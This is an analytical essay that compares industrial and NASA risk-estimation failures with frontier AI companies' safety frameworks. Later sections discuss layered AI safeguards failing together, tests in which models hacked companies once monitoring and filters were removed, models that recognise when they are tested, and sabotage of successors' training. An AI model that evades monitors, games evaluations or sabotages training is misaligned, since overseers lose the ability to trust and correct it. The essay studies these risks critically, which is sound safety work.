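On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The two reacted, the tank grew hot, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people.

The plant had plenty of safeguards on paper. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* reproduces a list that the company's director of health and safety gave to reporters in March 1985. It includes refrigeration, a temperature alarm, daily samples, an empty tank to take contaminated liquid, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) and an article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), a journal on industrial accidents, describe the state of the equipment that night:

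| Safeguard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Off, and moved to another part of the plant |
| High-temperature alarm | Not working |
| Pressure gauge | Operators thought it faulty and ignored it |
| Spare tank | Not empty |
| Scrubber | Not active, and too small for a release of this size |
| Flare tower | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water curtains | Reached 10 m; the scrubber's stack was 30 m high |

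An analyst who gave the refrigeration, alarm, spare tank, scrubber and flare a 1 in 10 chance each of being unavailable, and treated the failures as independent, would have put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 100,000. But the losses had related causes. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems*, staff did not keep the scrubber running because they assumed they would not need it while production was suspended. Poor maintenance was behind several of the other losses, including the corroded pipe and probably the gauges that nobody believed. A decision about how to run an idle plant can affect every safeguard on the site, and so can years of neglect. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that engineers tend to rely on failure probabilities for properly maintained parts, and that risk models seldom allow for lapses in maintenance.

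Some of the safeguards also depended on the same equipment. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, a series from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the accident to show how the failure of one pump can defeat several layers of protection. A table published by the Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019) applies a modern barrier analysis to the tank. Four of its entries are an alarm, a temperature gauge linked to a solvent quench, an automatic vent valve and a safety valve. At face value, the first three each fail 1 time in 10 and the safety valve 1 time in 100, so all four would fail together 1 time in 100,000 if their failures were independent. But the table gives none of them any credit, treating each as certain to fail. The alarm and the gauge both lose their credit because a failed pump had already set off a shared "Common Trouble" alarm, so a second problem could not produce a new warning. The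 table also gives a figure of 1 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 100 trillion, apparently the result with full credit for every barrier.

The safety valve opened and kept the tank from bursting, but it could protect the neighbours only if the scrubber and flare further along the pipe worked. The runaway reaction would have overwhelmed the scrubber even if it had been in working order. Failure rates measured on small leaks do not predict how barriers will perform in a runaway reaction, and an analyst who multiplies those rates assumes that every barrier can handle the load it faces.

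### Fuel tanks after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England and the vapour exploded. Operators of similar sites later sent the Health and Safety Executive analyses of how their tanks might overflow. Consultants did most of the analyses, using a method called layers of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, multiplies by the chance that each protective layer fails and by the chances of ignition and death, and compares the result with a target. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, looked at 15 of these studies, seven in detail.

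One site, which they call Company A, received kerosene by ship 25 times a year. A tank could overflow if a ship carried more than its papers stated. The analysts allowed 0.001 for such an excess, 0.001 for an outside checker missing it and 0.1 for the tank operator failing to notice:

25 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000025 a year

The analysts estimated that, without the site's protective layers, this cause would lead to an overflow once in 400,000 years. They then counted two layers, operators watching the level gauges and a separate high-level alarm, each with a 0.19 chance of failing. That lowered the estimate to about once in 11 million years.

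The operator watching the transfer may well be counted twice in this calculation, once as the 0.1 and again in the first layer. Multiplying the two factors of 0.001 also assumes that the checker works independently of the ship's papers. If the checker trusted the papers, one of those factors would become 1 and the estimate would rise a thousandfold. Chambers and colleagues concluded that Company A's frequencies were too low because the analysts had split each event into components and multiplied the figures for each. The company's study had found the existing protection sufficient.

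Company G began one accident sequence with the failure of its automatic tank gauge, then counted on alarms that depended on the same gauge. It also reduced its estimate tenfold by treating staff training and emergency procedures as if they were physical odds. The reviewers thought its protective layers shared too many components to be effective. Many of the 15 studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller served more than one. Some counted a small workforce twice, first as a reason nobody would be near the tank and then as a reason an explosion would be unlikely to kill anyone.

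The reviewers saw only the documents, not the sites, and warned that some of their own comments might be wrong. Despite their flaws, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or better system to prevent overfilling, typically one that closes the valve automatically. The errors mattered most where a low risk estimate allowed a company to make no changes.

### One hazard, ten scenarios

The fuel-tank studies also had trouble with the limit itself. Suppose that a hazard will cause a death 8 times in 100,000 years and that the company accepts 1 in 100,000. As a single hazard it exceeds the limit eightfold. An analyst then divides it into ten equally likely scenarios:

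0.00008 ÷ 10 = 0.000008 a year

Each scenario is now below 0.00001 and passes, although the plant and the underlying numbers are the same. Dividing the scenarios further makes passing even easier. The arithmetic is the same as for the maintenance worker whose five jobs each met the limit, but here the analyst has a good reason to divide, since an overflow caused by a stuck gauge needs a different safeguard from one caused by opening the wrong valve. The mistake is applying the whole limit to each scenario. Ten equal scenarios should each get a tenth of the limit, or someone should add the results before comparing the total with the limit.

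Company A used a target of 1 in a million a year. Chambers and colleagues could not tell whether this covered everything that might kill a worker on the site or just one hazard at one tank. Most of the other studies applied the same figure to "all risks" without explaining what that meant. Company B did better. It set a target of 6 in 10 million for its tank, after a tenfold reduction for the other dangers a person faces and an allowance for the tank's 60% share of the petrol deliveries. That implies a starting limit of 1 in 100,000:

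0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0000006 a year

The reviewers considered this reasonable. It took the company two multiplications, so the other firms can hardly have found the method beyond them.

### When nothing breaks

Combining the failure probabilities of individual parts, even correctly, will not reveal a danger that arises while every part works. For example, a chemical plant might rely on an operator to start its backup cooling by hand. If the main cooling stops, the pressure rises and the relief valve opens as designed. Detectors then sense the vapour and correctly sound the evacuation alarm. The operator leaves, as the procedure requires, so nobody starts the backup. A fault tree built only from component failures would not contain this sequence.

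The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. A system of ten parts has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which testing each part alone does not cover. Few of these will matter, but it is hard to know which without looking at the system as a whole.

After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, a National Research Council committee audited how NASA assessed the shuttle's risks. Its report, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), describes a method that examined hardware one item at a time. Engineers listed the ways each item could fail and traced the worst effect of each failure. If that effect was the loss of the crew or vehicle, the item went on a critical items list, and NASA needed a written justification to fly with it.

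Before the Challenger accident, NASA's critical items list for the space shuttle had 2,369 entries in its most serious categories. By November 1987 it had 4,686, partly because new rules extended the analysis to individual components. The count for the main engines' turbomachinery alone rose from 8 to 67. Yet 56 failures of the most serious class had already occurred in flight on the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, without the worst-case result. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management* chapter observes that listing the items does not establish how much each contributes to the risk. By contrast, analysts of a modern nuclear plant typically identified several million sequences that could melt the core and found that five to ten of them made up 90% of the risk.

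One committee member checked how NASA had analysed a single fault. If a device that separated hydrogen from the orbiter's water failed, hydrogen could enter the cooling and drinking supplies. NASA's analysis listed two effects, poorer performance by the flash evaporator (part of the cooling system) and less room to store water. It omitted what would happen to the thermal control system if the evaporators shut down between 140,000 and 100,000 feet, and that the crew might no longer know how much water was on board. The committee member could find no hazard analysis of hydrogen in the water. NASA had a separate analysis for the interfaces between the shuttle's main elements, but it did not cover this fault because all the equipment involved belonged to the orbiter.

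Everyone involved could have followed the rules and still missed those effects. The ground rules confined each analysis to one subsystem, and contractors traced a failure only into the neighbouring subsystems. NASA checked whether one event, such as an explosion, could disable a part and its backups together, but gave less attention to nearly simultaneous failures in different subsystems. The National Research Council recommended a "top-down" analysis that would treat the shuttle as a single system and expose gaps between the many "bottom-up" ones. Astronauts and flight controllers already had the broadest view of the shuttle, and controllers in training had found real problems while working across its elements.

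A better analysis of the whole shuttle might not have saved Challenger. The item-by-item analysis had already put the booster joint that failed on the critical items list, and engineers had seen its seals erode on earlier flights. But the justification for flying with the joint left out much of the evidence.

### How far calculated risk falls below actual risk

In both shuttle disasters, damage passed from one element to another. On Challenger, hot gas escaping past a booster's seals struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, in 2003, foam from the tank punctured the orbiter's wing. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett note in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal such scenarios. Tests of the complete vehicle might reveal them, but nobody could afford enough tests to show that the probability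 of disaster was low.

In their work for NASA, they try to measure how much risk is missed because of these and other omissions. They call a scenario unknown if nobody has thought of it, and underappreciated if people know of it but think it much less likely or less serious than it is. They class both shuttle accidents as underappreciated.

The shuttle estimates come from a risk model that analysts built after the Columbia accident and then applied to every earlier flight. It put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at 1 in 12. A second estimate used lower, present-day probabilities of debris strikes and booster failure, to approximate what a careful analyst could have calculated without knowing about the two accidents. The full estimate was about five times the second before the 25th flight, which was Challenger's last, and about three times the second before the 87th.

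Nuclear power gave a similar ratio. A landmark American study in 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues argue that only Fukushima came from a risk of the kind the study had included. One accident in some 15,000 years is close to the predicted rate, so the study apparently estimated the risks it included fairly accurately but left out those that caused the other two accidents. Three accidents are a small sample, however, and if the three core melts that Benjamin and colleagues attribute to Fukushima were counted separately, the ratio would rise from four to nearly seven.

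From such cases they conclude that in a complex system with little or no operating history, unknown and underappreciated risks typically come to four times the known risk, so the total is about five times what the analysts calculated. The extra risk varied from about as large as the known risk to ten times as large. It was negligible at first flight for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older one, and largest for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure.

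Analysing the parts separately explains only some of the shortfall. Overconfidence after successful flights, new technology and tight schedules also contributed. Two of NASA's own estimates hint at the effect of separate analysis. In 1995 the agency's first in-house probabilistic assessment put the chance of losing a shuttle crew at 1 in 131 per flight. A similar analysis in 1998, which did not integrate the shuttle's elements, put it at 1 in 234. Other differences between the two analyses could explain the lower estimate, but separate analysis would be expected to lower it.

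An AI company could not correct its own risk estimate by multiplying it by five, because the ratio applies only to a full probabilistic assessment, and Collman and colleagues found no process for producing one in the frameworks they reviewed. Rockets' total risk of loss typically halved over about 40 flights because engineers removed the cause of each failure as it appeared. AI models may not improve in this way, because when a company replaces one model with another, it may not know which of its earlier lessons still apply.

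### What is "the system"?

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aircraft, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately, because the same program can be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply this principle to AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, where their first question about any safety claim is "What is the system?" They have spent decades assessing safety-critical software and describe themselves as outsiders to AI development.

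Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a system consists of a mechanism and the environment in which it works. Hazards are in the environment, so nobody can judge a mechanism's safety without describing where it will operate. Engineers commonly draw the system's boundary too narrowly, around the equipment or, in AI, around the algorithm. A wider boundary would include the infrastructure that delivers the system and the people who use it, including those who use it in ways its designers never intended. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world in July 2024 as a reminder that distributing updates is also a source of risk, and that this risk takes up part of the total that society will tolerate.

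Kroll and colleagues find strong support in the record of modern airliners, where they say no accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its specification. They trace the failures to an earlier stage, when engineers decided what the specification should require. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice because its designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. They add that Boeing had pointed regulators to the same subsystem's good record in a military tanker, although its use in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

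Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents can happen when no component has failed. They see a model's scores for safety, fairness or alignment as properties of a component, and consider good scores necessary but not enough to establish that the system is safe. American health providers, for example, used a model to choose which patients should receive extra care, and its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure need. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have exposed the problem.

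Kroll and colleagues reject the study of catastrophic risk from hypothetical future AI, though the companies' frameworks exist in large part to address that risk. Their point about components does not depend on that view. If anything, it matters more for a system that can act on its own, because the system's effects depend heavily on what people connect it to.

### Separate thresholds and layered safeguards in AI

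AI companies mostly judge dangerous abilities one at a time. In its assessment of o3, for example, OpenAI made three separate findings and did not combine them. A model just below all three thresholds would pass the same way as one far below them. This is like dividing one hazard into ten scenarios, except that the company has no numbers to add up afterwards.

Abilities can also reinforce one another. A model inclined to tamper with its successors' training would be more dangerous if it were also a skilled hacker. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, so its assessments cover this combination only if the people who assess sabotage think to include it. A terrorist's use of a model and the model's own misbehaviour could both cause mass deaths, so the people at risk have an interest in the total risk, even though a company could object that it combines risks with different causes.

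A working system differs from a tested model partly in the tools it can use. Companies consider tools, as OpenAI did when it judged a model's hacking ability to be Critical, but a test with one set of tools covers little of what a model can reach in internal deployment. OpenAI's GPT-5 card also focuses on two models and does not establish what several agents might do together.

Layered safeguards raise the same difficulty as the barriers at Bhopal. A company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use. But it may have trained the filter and the model on similar examples, or built the monitor from a model with the same blind spots, so the layers could fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a second, differently built component to make a system safer, but they warn that it is very hard to establish by how much, and that one cannot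 simply assume the components fail independently. The company frameworks they examined in early 2025 did not discuss architectures such as layered defences or independent runtime checks, and relied instead on adjustments to the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Companies have since written more about monitoring and filters, but adding layers does not show whether they share a weakness.

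The tests in which Anthropic's models hacked three companies are a documented example of safeguards failing from a common cause. A single decision about how to run the tests had removed both the monitoring and the filters, much as the suspension of production at Bhopal gave staff a reason to leave the scrubber idle. A risk estimate that multiplied the failure rates of the filters and the monitoring would not have applied to those tests.

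Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closer to an argument about a whole, since it considers the company's models together and combines four claims into one conclusion about misalignment. The claims carry no numbers, so only an invented example can show how much their independence matters. Suppose that four kinds of evidence would each miss a dangerous model 1 time in 5. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it 1 time in 625. If a quarter of the misses came from a shared cause, such as a model that recognises when people are testing it, the result would be about 1 in 20:

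0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0505

A British government research programme supports a more formal proposal, "guaranteed safe" AI. Its proponents want a model of the world in which the AI will act, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks one against the other. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is more promising than what companies do, but find that it includes only three of the eight steps that engineers take for an aircraft. The missing steps include searching for hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them, which are the steps that tend to go wrong.

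### When dividing the work is sound

The best argument for dividing an assessment is that experts can check small claims. A specialist in pumps can judge whether 2 failures in 100 starts is realistic, but nobody is a specialist in the whole plant, and an impression that the plant is safe gives a critic little to test. Probabilistic assessment works by dividing a system into parts, and for nuclear plants it seems to have estimated the known dangers about right. The airliner record also shows that people can verify parts well once they know what to require of them.

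Bloomfield and Rushby accept dividing a claim into smaller ones only if the smaller claims, taken together, leave no way for the larger claim to be false. Someone therefore has to argue separately that the list of parts is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. A rocket's weight carries over because it is the sum of its parts' weights, but its safety carries over only if the analysts have also dealt with the connections between the parts. The fuel-tank studies did not meet the first requirement, because none of the 15 explained how its analysts had identified the ways a tank might overflow, so nobody could tell whether the list was complete.

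If a conclusion requires four claims to be true and experts are 95% confident in each, the safe assumption, whether or not the claims are related, is that the doubts add up, leaving 80% confidence in the conclusion. Adding the doubts can overstate the risk, but multiplying them can greatly understate it, so an analyst who doesn't know how the claims depend on each other should add them.

Analysing the parts separately therefore works best for mature systems, whose accidents have already exposed the important connections, and for parts that engineers have deliberately kept apart. Frontier AI has neither advantage. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the developer of a general-purpose model usually cannot know where customers will use it or what they will connect it to, and they suggest working through representative applications in detail instead. This is a real difficulty for public releases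 but a much smaller one for internal deployment, where the company chooses the tools, grants the permissions and employs the users. It could therefore describe the whole system before dividing it into parts.

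## How estimates are fitted to the answer that is wanted

After assessors settle the scope and work out how the parts combine, they still need a probability for each event. For a rare failure, or a machine that has hardly run, they have little evidence, and competent people can defend very different figures. The seven ammonia teams had no stake in the answer, yet some of their estimates differed by a factor of 10,000. In a range that wide, an organisation that needs a particular answer can usually find a respectable figure to support it without anyone lying.

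NASA's estimates of the danger to its astronauts are an unusually well-documented example. They span more than 40 years, and outsiders later examined how the agency reached them. The space shuttle also flew 135 times, enough to tell a good estimate from a very bad one.

### How NASA stopped calculating

In the 1960s, NASA calculated the risks of the Apollo flights to the Moon, and one probabilistic assessment put the chance of success below 5%, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021). NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo's head of reliability and safety decided that statistics had no value and that risk was reduced by attention to design. Jones, who works at NASA, takes these details from a 1989 article by Bell and Esch, but NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira,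 supported the main point in March 1986. He told Congress that the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, agree that the results discouraged NASA, but they think the results were wrong. The analysts had entered a cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of their best estimate, and the effect compounded across subsystems. Suppose a mission needs 60 subsystems to work and each fails 1 time in 200. The mission succeeds about 74% of the time. If the analyst cautiously enters 1 in 20 for each, the calculated chance of success falls to about 5%.

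Apollo's results favour Paté-Cornell and Dillon. Crews reached the lunar surface in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the odds of doing that well would have been one in 10 million. Jones could reply that the estimate described an early design, and that the alarm it caused made the engineers so careful. In either case, NASA could have kept the method and replaced the cautious inputs with realistic ones, but it gave up the method.

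NASA continued to quote probabilities. A few years later, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, people there often casually cited failure rates of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight, with little justification, to express confidence in their work.

### From 1 in 40 to 1 in 100,000

NASA had to calculate the risk again when it planned to launch Galileo, a probe to Jupiter, from the shuttle. Galileo carried plutonium, which an accident could scatter, and the White House used risk estimates to decide whether such launches should go ahead.

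The first study found that the greatest danger came from the solid-fuel boosters. Jones reports that about 1 in 40 had failed in past launches, but NASA made an "engineering judgment" to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that the study had disregarded the failure data it gathered and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". From the boosters' record, the Air Force put the failure rate closer to 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of such a failure at 1 in 100,000.

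Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA required the analysts on its early shuttle risk assessments to use the opinions of NASA's own experts as data. Those experts estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 flights without any formal analysis. The analysts then estimated the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about one in several thousand flights. Someone could have checked every step of the arithmetic without finding an error, because the optimism was in the inputs.

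Silveira defended NASA's figure to Congress by arguing that the historical record did not reflect advances in rocket design or the extra safety margins in rockets that carry people. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, made similar allowances in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986). He started from a count by Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of each new design might lower the rate to 1 in 50, and special care with parts and inspection might bring it just below 1 in 100. He thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. Feynman's allowances reduced the estimated failure rate about fourfold, while NASA's figure required a further thousandfold reduction, for which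 the agency offered no calculation.

Silveira called 1 in 100,000 a "design objective" but treated it as a finding by adding that NASA had built the boosters to that level. A 1985 NASA safety analysis did much the same when it stated that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the shuttle carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

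An interagency panel on nuclear launches put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000 and was still arguing with NASA when Challenger exploded. Its Pentagon member, Colonel John Joyce, testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's figure. The panel had probably stretched the data considerably itself. Its analysts used 1,903 earlier launches, of which about 79 would have failed at the rate in Ullian's count, compared with about two at 1 in 1,000. People who relied on the historical record therefore also reached very different estimates, depending on which rockets they counted and how much credit they gave for later improvements.

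Each shuttle flight used two boosters, and Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. The figures in the dispute therefore imply very different chances of at least one booster failure by then:

| Assumed failure rate per booster | Where the figure came from | Chance of at least one failure in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | Failure data in the first Galileo study | 72% |
| 1 in 100 | Air Force | 39% |
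| 1 in 1,000 | Interagency panel, and NASA's assumption in the Galileo study | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Johnson Space Center | 0.05% |

One accident is not enough to tell whether the risk was 1 in 40 or 1 in 100, and it could have been bad luck if the risk was 1 in 1,000. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the accident was a 1-in-2,000 event.

### What Feynman found at NASA

Feynman heard estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given launch that ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

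He found a similar spread for the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman then made a rough estimate of his own. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period and 3 in the second. He thought it fair to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds:

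250,000 ÷ 500 = 500

That gives one surprise per 500 uses of an engine. The shuttle had three engines, but it could abort with two, and some engine failures would not spread to the others. He therefore put the chance of losing a mission to unknown engine faults at no less than 1 in 500, before counting the known faults that nobody had fixed. The estimate is crude, but readers can see which assumptions they might dispute.

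NASA also had a calculation that was more elaborate than Feynman's but much less trustworthy. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber seals in the booster joints, and the agency used a model to predict how deep the erosion would go. The model assumed that erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, because that curve fitted data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice the value on the curve and others were half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Feynman wrote that the biggest mistake was to believe the model's answer.

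NASA officials were also reassured by an experiment in which a seal failed only after it was cut to a depth of one full radius. Erosion had reached a third of the radius, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its beams were designed not to crack at all, just as the seals were designed not to erode.

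In his conclusions to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Richard Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean they had hardly talked to their engineers. Jones quotes a retired NASA official whose account lies between the two and suggests that such estimates may be wrong without anyone having lied. The official recalled that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed the risk by what they thought acceptable, without verifying it.

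Feynman found one group at NASA that did not fool itself. A separate team took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and tested the shuttle's flight software as a customer would. It treated any error found at that stage as very serious and traced it to its origin. It had found such errors only about six times. The software's safety rested entirely on its test results, so nobody had to trust the programmers' opinion of their own reliability. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as an unnecessary expense so late in the shuttle's history, and Feynman urged NASA to resist.

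### The look back in 2011

As the shuttle programme ended, NASA's safety office in Houston used 30 years of experience to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reproduces part of a Florida Today article on the results. The chance of a catastrophe was about 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and it had fallen to 1 in 90 by 2011. (The version that Benjamin and colleagues used gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.) *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the disasters had exposed those causes.

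If the retrospective estimate is right, the engineers were also too optimistic about the early flights, by a factor of about ten. The estimate implies between two and three losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. The chance of one loss or none would have been about 1 in 4, so the estimate is compatible with what happened but may be somewhat high. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is close to what the engineers told Feynman.

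NASA could have known that the shuttle risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong by a factor of hundreds at least. Ullian's count of failed rockets was available before the Challenger accident, and Benjamin and colleagues show an early analysis that put the risk of losing a crew at 1 in 35. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite later work by Kaplan, who found that a statistical analysis of the shuttle's near misses could have pointed to a much higher risk before any crew died. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but this is true only of the precise figure.

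After Challenger, NASA had to pay for an independent assessment before it could launch Galileo. The assessment gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for the chance of losing the shuttle, about a thousand times higher than management's old figure. It also found that the plutonium posed little risk to the public. The Apollo administrator had feared that honest numbers would do irreparable harm, but NASA still launched the probe in 1989.

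Jones argues that the decision to drop risk analysis during Apollo was the fundamental cause of both shuttle disasters. Without estimates of the danger, designers put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and provided no means of escape during launch. This argument may overstate how much risk estimates would have changed. Jones also says the programme had to promise cheap and frequent flights to survive politically, and NASA might well have overruled an estimate that conflicted with those promises.

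### Sixteen members of staff

AI companies have far less of a record to disregard than NASA did. But as their models improve, tests that used to settle a question no longer do, and the companies have to support their conclusions with something else.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic had set score levels on shorter tasks, and it could easily rule the threshold out for any model that stayed below them. Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic ruled the threshold out mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long and complex tasks, and on a survey of its employees. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher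 or engineer, even with the tools and prompting methods likely to arrive soon.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because the model could not easily do these jobs. Anthropic's estimate of that ability, and therefore of the risk, rested primarily on the 16 answers.

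The answers were useful because these employees knew the job and had used the model for real work, which no short test reproduces. Anthropic also reasonably argued that its threshold was very high, so a model could beat the short tasks and still fail at a job that lasts for months. But 16 employees is a small sample. If Anthropic had drawn them at random, their unanimity would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of the staff disagreed. Staff opinion is also weak evidence about the model if the employees all overlook the same things, and they all worked for a business that wanted to release it.

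The staff agreed much less about something closer to their daily experience, how far the model raised productivity. *Special edition* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes a passage of the system card that puts their estimates between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. People who differ more than twentyfold about how much a model already helps them are not reliable judges of what it could do alone.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster in one experimental set-up. The threshold for that task was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of an expert's work. The result does not show that the model could hold down a research job, but it was a measurement, and opposing opinions outweighed it.

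Anthropic's case clearly resembles the booster study, in which judgement replaced inconvenient data, but it is better in several respects. Past rocket failures are direct evidence of how often a rocket will fail, whereas a score on a short task is only a proxy for doing a job. Anthropic disclosed that its tests were no longer decisive, and METR reviewed the argument using its own evidence, such as its estimates of how long a software task each Claude model could complete. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised that later frontier models exceeding it would get a sabotage risk report written to the standard for models above the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. That part of the stricter regime was therefore already in place if the 16 employees were wrong.

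The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safeguards. But he thought the system for making that decision had broken down, leaving the company to rely on "vibes". He added that every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic regularly uses surveys as evidence, including for Opus 4.5 and for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The Mythos Preview system card also gives examples of how the model fell short of Anthropic's research staff, which outsiders can dispute more specifically than a count of votes. By August 2026 the company was reporting scores on a test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Someone still has to judge what score would amount to replacing a researcher, but a rise of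 12.5 points is harder to overlook than a change in people's impressions.

Judgement does not always favour the company. When Anthropic stated, as Zinner reports, that it had met its newer threshold for automated research, it relied partly on its expectations for future models. If Anthropic used judgement only to reach comfortable answers, it would have waited until test results left it no choice.

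### "Low" and "very low"

Companies also have to word a conclusion when the evidence for it is weakening. Anthropic stated flatly that Opus 4.6 did not cross the thresholds for automated research or for the most dangerous help with weapons. It then repeated a warning from the previous model's card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". Someone who reads only the first statement will miss that Anthropic is less sure than before, and Anthropic does not say how much less. OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by saying that it treats gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Such wording allows a company to put the matching safeguards in place without having settled exactly what the model can do.

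Anthropic also expresses the remaining risk of misalignment in words, and its wording has changed. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) first summarised this risk as "low", then corrected the summary to "very low" in June to match the body of the document. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated very low, and reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. Later, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low rather than very low", explaining that recent disclosures about its models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

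Anthropic deserves credit for this last change, because it raised its estimate in response to bad news, which NASA's managers did not do as the seals eroded. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The June correction presumably fixed a drafting error, yet it moved the headline rating by one step, just as the incidents did. Opus 5's rating also depends on a comparison with another model's rating, so it needs revising when that rating changes, and without numbers it is hard to say by how much.

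NASA had the same trouble with the grids it used to grade each hazard as high, medium or low. Nobody can add a "low" to a "very low", and Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that such grades are very hard to combine into a statement about the whole system.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests also lose value if a model can tell that it is taking one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has harmful tendencies. A test catches nine out of ten harmful models and passes every safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 1%:

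(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011

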